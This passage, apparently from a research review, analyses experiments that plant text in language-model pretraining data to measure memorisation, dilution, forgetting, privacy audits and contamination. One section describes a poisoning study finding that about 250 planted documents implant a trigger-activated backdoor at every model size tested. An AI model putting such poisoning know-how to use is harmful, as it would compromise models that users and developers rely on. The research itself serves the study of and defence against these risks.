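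The standard models also serve as a check on the random assignment. They never trained on any of the items, so their scores should differ between dose groups only by chance. In Wei and colleagues' membership inference tests on the 8-billion-parameter standard model trained on 500 billion tokens, the AUC stayed between 0.45 and 0.55 at every dose.

That check changes how the smallest effects should be interpreted. For book passages with a dose of 1, the loss-based AUC was 0.539 in the perturbed model and 0.522 in the standard model, which had trained on neither the planted nor the withheld passages. More than half of the apparent signal therefore probably came from the random draw, which put slightly easier passages in the planted group. For biographies, the draw put slightly harder ones in the planted group. The AUC was 0.538 in the perturbed model and 0.489 in the standard one, so the perturbed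 model's figure probably understates the effect. Subtracting the gap between the groups in the standard model from the gap in the perturbed model corrects for most of this chance difference.

### Why one run cannot show how runs vary

If 1,000 items are planted in one training run, they all share the same random initial parameters and the same random data order. If these happen to make the model memorise a little more than usual, they can raise the effect for every item at once. The estimate is therefore subject to chance variation both between items and between runs, and planting more items in the same run averages out only the variation between items.

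Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. Two runs would differ by about 0.34 on average, even with a million items in each. A researcher with only one run might report a margin of error of 0.09 and have no evidence that the next run's estimate could easily fall outside it.

The Hubble design has only one model for each of its eight combinations, so a comparison between the two amounts of data at a given size uses one run of each. Repeating the runs would take a lot of computing time, since training one 8-billion-parameter model on just 100 billion tokens took 7,620 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single processor). Similar patterns appear at both model sizes and in many kinds of text, which is indirectly reassuring. Bordt and Pawelczyk interpret an earlier study of fifty pretraining runs as evidence that training is surprisingly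 stable when the starting parameters and data order change. But researchers cannot infer from this general stability how much the effect of one particular dose varies.

Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the random differences between two runs instead of measuring them. They gave their experimental model the same starting parameters as an existing OLMo 2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained it on the same batches, apart from the planted material. This makes it easier to attribute a difference between the two models to the planting, but it doesn't show whether the effect would be the same with different starting parameters.

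### When planted items affect one another

The notation Yᵢ(d) assumes that the result for an item depends only on its own dose. Interference breaks this assumption. If the other planted items change how the model handles a withheld item, the result for that item no longer shows what would have happened if nothing had been planted.

Wei and colleagues had this problem with ELLie, a benchmark about sentences that leave out words. Many of its items share a first sentence and differ only in the second, so the search for duplicates treated them as separate. The random draw then gave some items in a set a dose of 0 and others a dose of 16. The perturbed models answered more than half of the withheld questions correctly, while the standard models answered almost none of the questions correctly. Comparing planted with withheld items would have missed much of what the perturbed models had learned,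 and Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not use ELLie to study dilution. One remedy is to give all the items in a related set the same dose. For WinoGrande, where questions come in pairs with opposite answers, Wei and colleagues put only one question from each pair in the pool.

Interference can also make an effect look too large. The perturbed models scored lower than the standard models on withheld WinoGrande questions, which widens the gap between withheld and planted questions even if scores on the planted ones did not rise any further.

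To test whether the three risks interfered with one another, Wei and colleagues trained three more models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The training data for each model included only one type of planted text: the copyright texts, the personal details or the benchmark questions. On the relevant tests, each model closely matched the one trained on all three types. This is good evidence that the book passages, for example, did not noticeably change the average results for the biographies. The comparison could not have revealed the problem with ELLie, because its related items were all in the same model's training data. Wei and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with 8 billion parameters.

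### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk deliberately put ten unrelated experiments into the same training run. The planted material included canaries, benchmark answers, arithmetic puzzles, passages about fictional subjects and trigger phrases that make the model repeat its prompt. One experiment came from researchers who didn't know the details of the others. Training the main model on 210 billion tokens took 15 days on a machine with eight processors.

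Together the experiments altered 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. About 2.6 billion of these were ordinary text from the same source as the rest, which might have been in the data anyway after a different shuffle. The more unusual material made up about 0.5% of the data. On 10,000 benchmark questions that the researchers kept out of the experiments, the model trained with the experiments scored 55.15%, and the model trained without them scored 55.51%. The difference of 36 questions is small enough to be chance.

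Not all ten experiments assigned doses at random. For the fictional subjects, a program measured the model's knowledge every 1,000 steps and adjusted how often the facts would appear, so that the knowledge followed a planned curve. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions about them correctly. Adjusting doses during training is a practical way to find out how much repetition a model needs. But if the program gave more copies to facts that were harder to learn, comparing facts by dose would be misleading, because facts with higher doses would also tend to be harder.

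Similar overall accuracy does not rule out interference, because one experiment could change the result of another without changing the model's average performance. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the result of each has the same distribution whichever of the others are in the run:

Yᵢ with experiment i alone ≅ Yᵢ with experiment i and any set of the others

Here Yᵢ is the result of experiment i, and ≅ means "has the same distribution as". Ten experiments can form 1,024 combinations, so nobody could check this by training a model for each one.

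### Testing for dependence before training

Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore devised a test that needs less compute. They took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 and trained it for 100 steps with about 1% of the data replaced by material from one experiment. Then they measured the results of all the experiments they could test in this way. They repeated this for each experiment and once with all the material together. Each row of the resulting table shows how one experiment's material changed every result. To see how much the scores fluctuate anyway, they also trained the model for 2,000 steps without planted material and measured it every 100 steps.

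Bordt and Pawelczyk first tried the method on ten benchmarks that they expected to be connected. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They suspect that such benchmarks contain similar questions. Two experiments that each added the answers to one of these benchmarks to the training data would therefore distort each other's results if they shared a training run.

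When they applied the test to their own experiments, they found no significant effect of one on another. The results were similar with a much later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The software they released with the study, *Pretrain Experiments*, lets other researchers insert texts at exact positions in the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and run tests of this kind.

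The test covers 100 steps and the full run had 100,000, so the test could miss an interaction that builds up slowly. It uses a single measure for each experiment and can detect only effects larger than ordinary fluctuations. Most of the table shows how planting one experiment's material changes the score on another experiment whose material is not in the data. An experiment could leave that score unchanged and still affect how strongly the model learns the other material when both are present. Only the final row, with everything planted together, provides evidence about this.

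The method also cannot test experiments that depend on the absence of a text. One of the ten examined whether a model can complete passages that the researchers had removed from its data. The checkpoint had already trained on those passages, and leaving them out for another 100 steps would not undo that. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn of a related difficulty, the privacy onion effect. When developers delete the examples that a model memorises most strongly, it may memorise others more strongly. Training a checkpoint for a few more steps may not reveal such changes.

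### Privacy audits in one run

Random planting in a single run can also support a formal statistical claim about privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data can have only a small influence on the result of training. Including that person can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance called δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Developers usually obtain the guarantee by limiting each example's influence on the gradient and adding random noise. A proof then gives an upper limit for ε, and an audit is used to find a lower limit. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, the proof or the program contains an error.

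Traditional audits train hundreds of models with and without one example. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) instead uses many canaries in one run. The auditor tosses a fair coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model and then scores the canaries with membership inference. The auditor guesses whether a canary was included only for those with the highest and lowest scores.

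Before training, the odds that a given canary is in the data are even. If ε limits its influence and δ is zero, the finished model can shift those odds to at most e^ε to 1. The probability of a correct guess is therefore at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

An auditor can expect to guess correctly at most 50% of the time if ε is 0, 73% if it is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 98% if it is 4. Suppose an auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. If ε were below about 1.6, the chance of getting at least 90 right would be less than 5%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that ε is at least 1.6.

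The calculation treats the guesses as separate tosses of a biased coin, although they all depend on the same model. Earlier researchers had used similar shortcuts without proof. Steinke and colleagues proved that the limit on correct guesses holds despite this dependence, provided the coin tosses that assigned the canaries were independent and δ is small. They audited an image classifier trained with an upper limit of 4 for ε and obtained a lower limit of 1.8. Under the guarantee, one example could change probabilities by a factor of up to 55, and the audit established that the true factor was at least 6.

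One run is enough for this audit because differential privacy limits the chance of guessing well in any run. A run with far more correct guesses than the guarantee makes likely is therefore evidence against it, even if the auditor does not know what a typical run would look like. Measuring how an average effect varies between runs would require more than one.

Passing the audit is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a model can pass and still have poor privacy. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, give the example of a program that outputs only whether the sum of its input bits is odd or even. The program offers no privacy in the formal sense, because anyone who knows all the bits but one can work out the last, but an auditor who knows none of them can do no better than guess. Keinan and colleagues identify this kind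 of interference between inputs as the main obstacle to precise audits in one run. They also show that an audit can miss a program that exposes only a few people, or one that leaks everything but only rarely.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes auditing models after release when their developers did not randomly assign texts to the training data. The auditor has to correct for existing differences between the texts inside and outside the training data, which random assignment would have balanced.

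### An invented disease on the open web

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by screens. They uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. She described the project in an interview with Feltman, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She also mentioned the condition in blogs. She filled the studies with obvious jokes, including a lead author whose name translates as "the Lying Loser" and acknowledgements thanking colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. When she described the symptoms to chatbots, they first suggested real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They eventually suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned screens.

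Since the word was new, its appearance in the chatbots' answers is good evidence that it originally came from the planted pages. But it is not clear that the chatbots learned it in training. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that such systems also take in current information from the internet, so a chatbot may have found the word through a search.

The project cannot show how many pages it took either. A peer-reviewed paper later cited bixonimania as an emerging condition, and Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made the chatbots treat the disease as more credible. She may be right, but companies were also releasing new models, and she had no comparable invented disease without such a citation. To separate these influences, she would have needed to invent many diseases, randomly assign each one blog posts, preprints or nothing, and question the chatbots with web search turned off. But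 publishing more false medical information would have put more patients at risk. Researchers can avoid that risk by planting the information only in the training data of a research model.

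## How many repetitions it takes

A dose-response curve shows how the effect of a planted item depends on its dose, here the number of times it appears in the training data. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured such curves for questions from seven benchmarks. They inserted each question with its correct answer 4, 12, 36 or 144 times at random positions, and withheld 10,000 other questions. They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing according to the Chinchilla scaling law. The last four columns of the table show how much more accurate each model was on planted than on withheld questions, in percentage points.

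| Parameters | Training tokens | Accuracy on withheld questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 42.2% | 5.9 | 14.7 | 38.5 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 44.7% | 11.0 | 25.2 | 44.5 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 49.2% | 15.6 | 32.1 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 52.1% | 15.6 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 43.3 |

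In the largest model, each of the first 4 copies of a fact raised accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, each of the next 8 by 1.8, and each of the last 108 by 0.03. The gains shrink mainly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. At 144 copies, all four models answered more than 95% of the planted questions correctly. The smallest model had more room to improve, and each of its first 36 copies added about one point.

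The researchers also considered planting questions only once. In preliminary trials, this often changed accuracy by one or two points, too little to distinguish reliably from chance.

The loss can reveal differences between doses that are too small to change the model's answers. Wei and colleagues report AUCs for the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens. For passages from little-read books, these imply an average shift in loss of about 0.06 standard deviations at a dose of 1, 0.25 at 4, 0.9 at 16 and 3.6 at 64, after correcting for the chance difference in the standard model. The shift is therefore roughly 0.06 per copy at every dose. The figure for a single copy is imprecise, and the one for 64 copies depends heavily on the assumption that losses are normally distributed. Still, the calculation suggests that the trace builds up steadily, with no particular dose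 at which memorisation begins. A test can show a sudden jump because the model passes it only when the trace is strong enough.

### Different texts and different details

The dose at which researchers first notice an effect therefore depends on the text and the test. These are results for the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens:

| Planted text | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
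| Questions from three benchmarks (PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA) | Accuracy | Higher from 1 copy |
| One of two sentences with the same meaning | Lower loss on the planted version | Preference from 4 copies |
| Wikipedia passages | Loss | Clear difference at 4 copies |
| Wikipedia passages | Word-for-word continuation | Difference from 16 copies |
| Biographies | One missing detail, given most of the others | Almost always correct at 16 copies |
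| Chats | Choice of username from ten, given the personality | 34% correct at 64 copies |

Even details from the same biography can differ in how well models learn them. Wei and colleagues gave the Hubble models a person's name and nationality and asked them to choose the correct detail from a list. After many repetitions, the models chose most details almost perfectly but the correct occupation less than half the time. They could produce the person's 32-character identification code when the prompt contained the whole biography up to the code, but when it contained only the name, they produced a generic statement about the person instead.

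Email addresses were easy to extract with every kind of prompt. The person's name may have helped, since in the researchers' example Dora Sloan's address is dora@gmail.com. But when the models had to choose from a list, the wrong addresses closely resembled the right one, so resemblance to the name was not enough to identify it.

Wei and colleagues found no noticeable difference in how readily models with 1 billion parameters memorised popular and little-read books, and only a slight difference for models with 8 billion. They had expected models to memorise popular books more readily, because other web pages are more likely to discuss them.

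### Dilution

On nearly all the Hubble tests, the 8-billion-parameter model's memorisation increased more slowly with the number of repetitions when Wei and colleagues trained it on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. They call this dilution and recommend it, along with removing duplicates, to reduce the risks from sensitive text.

With five times as much data, the copies of an item are further apart. Training on 100 billion tokens took 48,000 steps, so an item with a dose of 16 appeared about once every 3,000 steps. With 500 billion tokens, it appeared about once every 15,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues attribute the dilution to forgetting between copies.

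Diluting the planted copies with more training data weakens their effect but does not always lower the score. Wei and colleagues' standard 8-billion-parameter models scored 28.0% on MMLU after 100 billion tokens and 53.9% after 500 billion. A model trained on more data could therefore answer more of the planted questions correctly even if it learned less from the planted copies.

Bordt and colleagues tested how adding training data dilutes the effect of planted questions. They kept the model at 124 million parameters and planted each question 12 times. With about 5 billion training tokens, the planted questions had an advantage of 18 percentage points. With about 37 billion, the researchers could no longer distinguish the advantage from zero.

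Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the benchmark experiment in their shared run of 210 billion tokens. Their main 1.5-billion-parameter model had an advantage on planted questions of about 1 percentage point with 4 copies and 19 points with 144. In the earlier study, a model of almost the same size trained on 32 billion tokens had advantages of 15.6 and 43.3 points. The comparison is approximate because the models had different architectures and the questions had different formats, but more data seems to have removed over 90% of the effect of 4 copies and just over half the effect of 144.

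### Adjusting the dose until the model knows the fact

Bordt and Pawelczyk also used a program that adjusted how often the planted facts appeared in training to keep the model's knowledge of them on a planned curve.

They used four of the invented passages from Chang and colleagues' study and had the language model GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase each one 10,000 times. For each passage they also wrote four questions that a model would be very unlikely to answer without training on that passage. The probe was the average probability the model gave to the correct answers. Its target rose in a straight line from 0 at the start of training to 0.08 at the end. They chose 0.08 after short trials comparing the probe's value with the model's ability to generate correct answers.

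Every 1,000 steps, the program measured the probe and set the number of paraphrases for the next 1,000 steps:

- If the probe was more than 5% below the target, the program doubled the number.
- If the probe was more than 5% above the target, the program halved the number.
- Otherwise, the program left the number unchanged.

Early in training this caused sudden spikes in the number of inserted texts. The researchers therefore limited each change to 256 texts after step 19,000 and to 64 after step 59,000. For example, the target at step 50,000 of 100,000 was 0.04. If the probe was then 0.03 and the program had just inserted 500 paraphrases, doubling would have raised the number to 1,000, but the limit allowed only 756.

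The probe fluctuated but rose with the target for most of the run. It ended at 0.05, below the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of the questions about the passages correctly. Late in training, the program could add no more than 64 texts at a time, which may have contributed to the shortfall.

The program inserted 26 million tokens in total (0.012% of the training data), or about 6.5 million per passage (0.003%). If each paraphrase had 200 tokens, the training data would have contained more than 30,000 paraphrases of each passage, and the model still got three-quarters of the questions wrong.

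In the Hubble biographies, 16 copies were enough for almost perfect recovery of a missing detail, but the test was very different. The Hubble prompts contained most of the biography in its original wording, whereas Bordt and Pawelczyk asked questions without the passage. Their model was also less than a fifth of the size of the Hubble model and trained on about twice as much data.

The control program also made the total larger than necessary. It kept the model's knowledge close to the target throughout training, so it had to keep inserting copies to offset forgetting. A developer who needed the model to know the fact only at the end might need far fewer. Bordt and Pawelczyk treat 0.003% as an approximation, noting that the rate of insertion varied and that paraphrases written by GPT-4.1 nano may be less informative than natural texts. That percentage is the amount of text this procedure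 used, and the minimum could be much lower.

### A nearly constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a case in which a fixed number of planted texts kept their effect as training data grew, although dilution suggests the effect should weaken. They studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its prompt contains a particular trigger. An attacker could try to create one by publishing documents that end up in training data.

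The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in the training data, and trained three models with different random seeds for each combination of model size, amount of training data and number of planted documents. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much ordinary data as the smallest.

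At every model size, 100 documents failed to create the backdoor and 250 succeeded. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If their share of the data had determined success, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 documents. Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished assistant. In smaller experiments, further training on the desired behaviour removed most of the effect.

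### Why both results can be right

Hubble's dilution result compares models of the same size, while Souly and colleagues increased size and data together in their main comparison. Bordt and colleagues varied size and data both separately and together. When they trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, the effect of 4 copies rose from 5 percentage points at 124 million parameters to 20 points at 1.6 billion. When they kept the size fixed and added data, the effect shrank. When they increased both, the effect rose from 5.9 to 15.6 points and then stayed there, although the amount of data doubled between the last two models.

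Larger models learn more from each copy, which can offset the dilution from adding more data. This is good evidence that growth in model size helps explain why the same number of documents worked for all of Souly and colleagues' models. It also limits the practical value of dilution, because a developer who doubles both the data and the model size may not reduce memorisation at all.

Growth in model size cannot be the whole explanation, though. Souly and colleagues also trained their 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and twice the usual amount of data, and the backdoor was about equally strong across this fourfold range. In separate fine-tuning experiments, they kept the model the same and increased the ordinary data a hundredfold, and the number of planted documents needed barely changed. A formula they fitted to one set of these results implies that the increase would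 raise the number needed by only about three, but they caution that other formulas could fit equally well.

Part of the remaining difference may come from the number of repetitions. All 250 documents teach the same behaviour, so they are more like 250 copies of one item than 250 separate items. Dilution is also hard to detect in recall tests when an item is repeated this often. With 256 copies, the loss-based test separated planted from withheld book passages almost perfectly, even in the one-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens.

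Souly and colleagues also tested widely spaced numbers of poisoned documents. The backdoor worked with 250 documents and failed with 100, so the number needed lies somewhere in between and could have more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest without changing either result. However, when they measured the backdoor's strength throughout training, it developed similarly in models of different sizes, especially with 500 documents, which makes a large increase less likely.

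The number of repetitions needed may also depend on the kind of behaviour. A benchmark question uses ordinary words, and training on other text keeps changing the model's predictions for them. Later training has less opportunity to change the response to a trigger that appears almost nowhere else. This would fit the strong traces left by canaries made of rare tokens, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would plant facts and a triggered behaviour at the same doses in models of one size and vary only the amount of other data. So far, the evidence that model size matters is stronger than the evidence that recall and triggered behaviour differ.

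### Exact copies and paraphrases

Counting repetitions also requires deciding whether a reworded text is another copy. Wei and colleagues trained two more models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. They replaced the repeated biographies and MMLU questions with paraphrases by GPT-4.1 mini. A biography planted 16 times appeared in 16 different wordings, and a program checked that each version contained every personal detail.

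Whether paraphrases helped depended on the prompt. When it included the whole original biography except for one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies picked the missing detail from a list with 100% accuracy, compared with 89% for the model trained on paraphrases. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better at high doses.

A likely explanation is that exact copies always present a detail after the same words, so the model comes to depend on those words. Paraphrases change the surrounding words but keep the person and the detail together. Wei and colleagues conclude that paraphrases produce a stronger memory for meaning, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's results. Chang and colleagues also found that models forget paraphrased passages more slowly than exact duplicates.

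The advantage did not extend to the model with one billion parameters, which could not generate the personal details after training on paraphrases. For a larger model, though, removing exact duplicates may not be enough to protect someone's privacy. If many websites describe the same person in different words, those descriptions will stay in the data, and they may make it easier to get the details from the model using only the person's name.

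Wei and colleagues found that both models did no better than chance on the original MMLU questions after training on paraphrases of them. The researchers suspect that a handful of planted questions is too little for a model to learn more than their wording. The multiple-choice format may also have hidden anything the models did learn. Without planted questions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens answered only 28% of MMLU questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%, so it may have been unable to use the format at all.

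## How long planted knowledge lasts

Bordt and colleagues attribute dilution to forgetting between copies, but a finished model's score does not show how quickly the model forgot a planted text. Chang and colleagues measured this directly by testing OLMo on their invented passages after every training step.

Their main experiment started from a checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens. Each step processed 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. To insert a passage, the researchers put it at the front of a sequence and cut the same number of tokens from the end. They split their 120 passages into three groups of 40:

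- They inserted the first group ten times, 100 steps apart, in a different wording each time.
- They inserted the second group ten times at the same intervals, always in the same wording.
- They inserted the third group only once, at the start.

After 1,000 steps they trained the model on ordinary text alone for another 1,500.

Chang and colleagues compared each probe's score with its score before the first insertion, not with the scores for withheld passages, so some of the rise may come from the model learning the passages' shared style.

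### Gain and retention

The effect of an insertion takes several steps to develop. OLMo's training program shifts the parameters along a running average of recent gradients, so each batch keeps influencing later steps with a weight that shrinks by 10% per step. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of that weight is left. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the highest log-probability within 50 steps of an insertion and called the rise up to this peak the effectivity, or immediate gain:

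gain = ℓ(peak) − ℓ(just before the insertion)

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the missing words. Retention is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = [ℓ(t steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first insertion)] / [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before the first insertion)]

If the log-probability is −8.0 before the first insertion, −5.0 at the last peak and −6.5 later, retention is 1.5 / 3.0, or 50%. The probability itself has fallen by more than half, from 0.67% to 0.15%, but retention is still 50% because the formula compares logarithms. A retention of zero means that the log-probability has returned to its value before the first insertion.

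The gain was largest the first time a model trained on a passage. Exact copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, so the two groups had reached similar levels by 2,000 steps.

### The forgetting curve

When Chang and colleagues plotted retention against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last peak, the points fell roughly on a straight line. They describe its slope with a decay constant, a:

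R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

These are the constants for the checkpoint at 500 billion tokens:

| Probe | Exact copies | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Combination of sentences | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Probes that combine sentences lost the smallest share of their gain.

The constants depend on the base of the logarithm, which Chang and colleagues write only as "log". Their estimates of when retention reaches zero show that the base is 10. For exact copies and same-wording probes, the estimate is 11.02 on a logarithmic scale of tokens. In base 10, that is 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps, which is plausible. With natural logarithms, it would be about 61,000 tokens, less than 2% of a single step. A constant of 0.25 therefore means that the model loses 25 percentage points of the gain each time the number of steps grows tenfold.

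The constants and the zero points together give these approximate values for same-wording probes:

| Steps since the last peak | Retention, exact copies | Retention, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 16% |
| 25,000 | 0% | 7% |

The model loses as much of the planted knowledge between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as it does between steps 100 and 1,000. The last two rows are extrapolations, because the researchers followed the model for only about 1,500 steps after the insertions.

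Chang and colleagues call this relationship a power law, but a power law has a different formula, R(t) = c · t⁻ᵇ, under which retention keeps shrinking without reaching zero. A power law through the first two values for exact copies would still give a retention of about 16% after 25,000 steps. The two curves are hard to tell apart over the range the researchers observed.

### The longest interval between encounters

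The choice of curve matters because Chang and colleagues rely on the point where the line reaches zero. They conclude that if a fact recurs only after its retention has reached zero, the model starts over each time and never learns it, however long it trains. They call the longest interval that still allows learning the learnability threshold, which would be about 105 billion tokens for exact copies. They suggest that this threshold explains why models know popular facts and miss rare ones, and that larger and more varied training data help because more facts then recur often enough to be learned.

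The general idea is plausible, but the figure is uncertain. A small change in the slope greatly changes the estimated interval. With a constant of 0.24 instead of 0.25 and the same starting point, it would be about 37,000 steps instead of 25,000. If forgetting follows a power law, there is no such threshold. Chang and colleagues warn that the true threshold may differ from their estimate and probably varies between facts, for example with the number of related facts in the data. They spaced all their insertions 100 steps apart, so they did not test whether a model fails to learn a fact that recurs at much longer intervals.

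A model may fail to produce a fact even if the fact recurs within the interval. Suppose each encounter adds 1.0 to the fact's log-probability and 35% of the accumulated gain remains at the next encounter. The gain would peak at 1.0, 1.35 and 1.47 after the first three encounters and eventually level off at 1.54. If the model needs a gain of 5 to produce the fact, longer training at the same frequency will not help, and the fact has to appear more often.

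### Batch size

Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128 sequences per step instead of 2,048. Each passage made up a larger share of its batch, and the immediate gain was larger, but the model also forgot faster. For same-wording probes at the same checkpoint, the decay constant rose from 0.25 to 0.31 for exact copies and from 0.21 to 0.31 for paraphrases. The constant for combining sentences after training on paraphrases rose most, from 0.15 to 0.26.

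The estimated interval for exact copies shrank from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37. Most of this comes from the smaller steps, each of which processes a sixteenth as many tokens. Counted in steps, the interval shrank only by a factor of 2.3, from 25,000 in the original experiment to about 10,800. This suggests that forgetting depends largely on how many times the parameters have changed, and less on how much text the model has processed.

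Chang and colleagues conclude that large batches help models keep what they learn, but they tried only two batch sizes, kept the learning rate the same, and restarted the optimiser, which holds the running average of gradients. A developer who uses smaller batches would often choose a lower learning rate too, which might slow the forgetting. Chang and colleagues found slower forgetting at their latest checkpoint, where the learning rate was lower, and the difference disappeared when they gave all the checkpoints the same rate.

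### Forgetting measured against withheld documents

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, followed planted texts for much longer and compared them with withheld ones. They reran the final pretraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, which covers 50 billion tokens in 23,852 steps. They made 7,814 pairs of documents similar in length and difficulty, drawn from research papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts, and planted one document from each pair, chosen by coin toss. Their control was a run of the same stage that the model's developers had already released. It had the same starting parameters and data order, but had trained on neither document of any pair.

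For the 4,832 pairs in which the planted document was new to the model and appeared once, the effect at the end of the stage was 0.0221 per token. This means that training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable, on average, than training on similar documents did. The withheld documents also gained 0.0243 per token over the control, apparently because the model had trained on similar texts. Without the withheld documents as a comparison, the researchers would have overestimated the effect by a factor of about two.

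Banaei and colleagues scored all the documents at a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The effect was close to zero until a document was inserted, then jumped and began to fall. It was down to 68% of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. True retention is lower, because the first checkpoint came on average 495 steps after the insertion, when some of the gain had already been lost.

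These figures allow a check of Chang's line outside the range of the original data. With its value at 495 steps taken as the peak, the line gives 72%, 41% and 15% at the midpoints of the three periods. The close match is partly luck, since Banaei and colleagues used a smaller model, half as many tokens per step and a learning rate that fell to zero. Still, it suggests that retention keeps falling in roughly the same way for at least 14,000 steps. Their last figure is slightly above the line, as expected if the curve flattens before reaching zero, but the difference is too small to decide between the two shapes.

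### When attacks and benchmarks stop detecting the text

*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) defines forgetting by whether an attacker can still detect an example, which is what matters to someone whose personal details are in the training data. An example counts as forgotten after k training steps if a given privacy attack then succeeds no more often than a chosen rate, such as the 50% expected from random guessing.

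To measure how long planted examples last, researchers trained two models on the same data and added a set of planted examples to only one model's training. They then trained both on ordinary data and repeatedly tested whether an attack could distinguish them. Their language model had 110 million parameters and made one pass through a large collection of web text. They inserted a single batch of 4,096 canaries made of random tokens, in which each distinct canary appeared between 1 and 100 times. Exposure scores fell afterwards at every repetition count.

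Forgetting could take a long time. In an image classifier that had trained on the planted pictures ten times, the attack's precision (the share of its "yes" guesses that were right) stayed very high for many passes through the data, and took ten passes, or about 50,000 steps, to fall to roughly 65%. Jagielski and colleagues point out that differential privacy with an ε of about 0.6 would allow this much success. Unlike a differential privacy guarantee, though, their result applies only to the attack they used.

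"Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples" attributes forgetting to the randomness of training, because models trained deterministically did not forget. It also concludes that early examples in a very large training run may gain some privacy at the expense of later ones.

In Bordt and Pawelczyk's shared run, the model similarly lost much of the advantage it had gained on planted benchmark questions. With 4 copies in 100,000 steps, a question comes up about every 25,000 steps, the interval at which Chang's line reaches zero. With 144 copies, it comes up about every 700 steps, when a third or more of the gain would remain. The models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but forgetting at roughly this speed would explain why the final advantage was about 1 percentage point with 4 copies and 19 points with 144.

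In another part of the same run, Bordt and Pawelczyk tracked three ordinary batches of text. The probability the model assigned to each batch jumped immediately after it trained on that batch, then much of the gain disappeared. Forgetting therefore also happens with ordinary text, not only with invented passages or random strings.

### Erased or only hard to retrieve

All of these tests can fail either because later training removed the trace of a text from the parameters or because the trace remains in a form that the test does not detect. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* that the trace often remains undetected.

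They used passages already in the training data rather than planting new ones. They searched the data of two open models, Pythia 1B and Amber-7B, for passages that appeared only once, early in training, and kept those complex enough that a compression program could not shrink them below 80% of their original length. At successive checkpoints, they gave the model 32 tokens of a passage, had it generate the next 64, and counted the token changes needed to turn its output into the original.

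The average number of changes showed no clear trend between checkpoints. For individual passages, the model's output came closer to the text about as often as it moved further away. Pythia could not reproduce some passages at step 10,000 of its training but could do so again by step 19,000, although Duan and colleagues found no further copies in between. They also recovered some passages by adding random noise to the parameters. Random noise contains no information about a passage, so if the model then reproduces a long and unguessable text, the information must already have been in the parameters.

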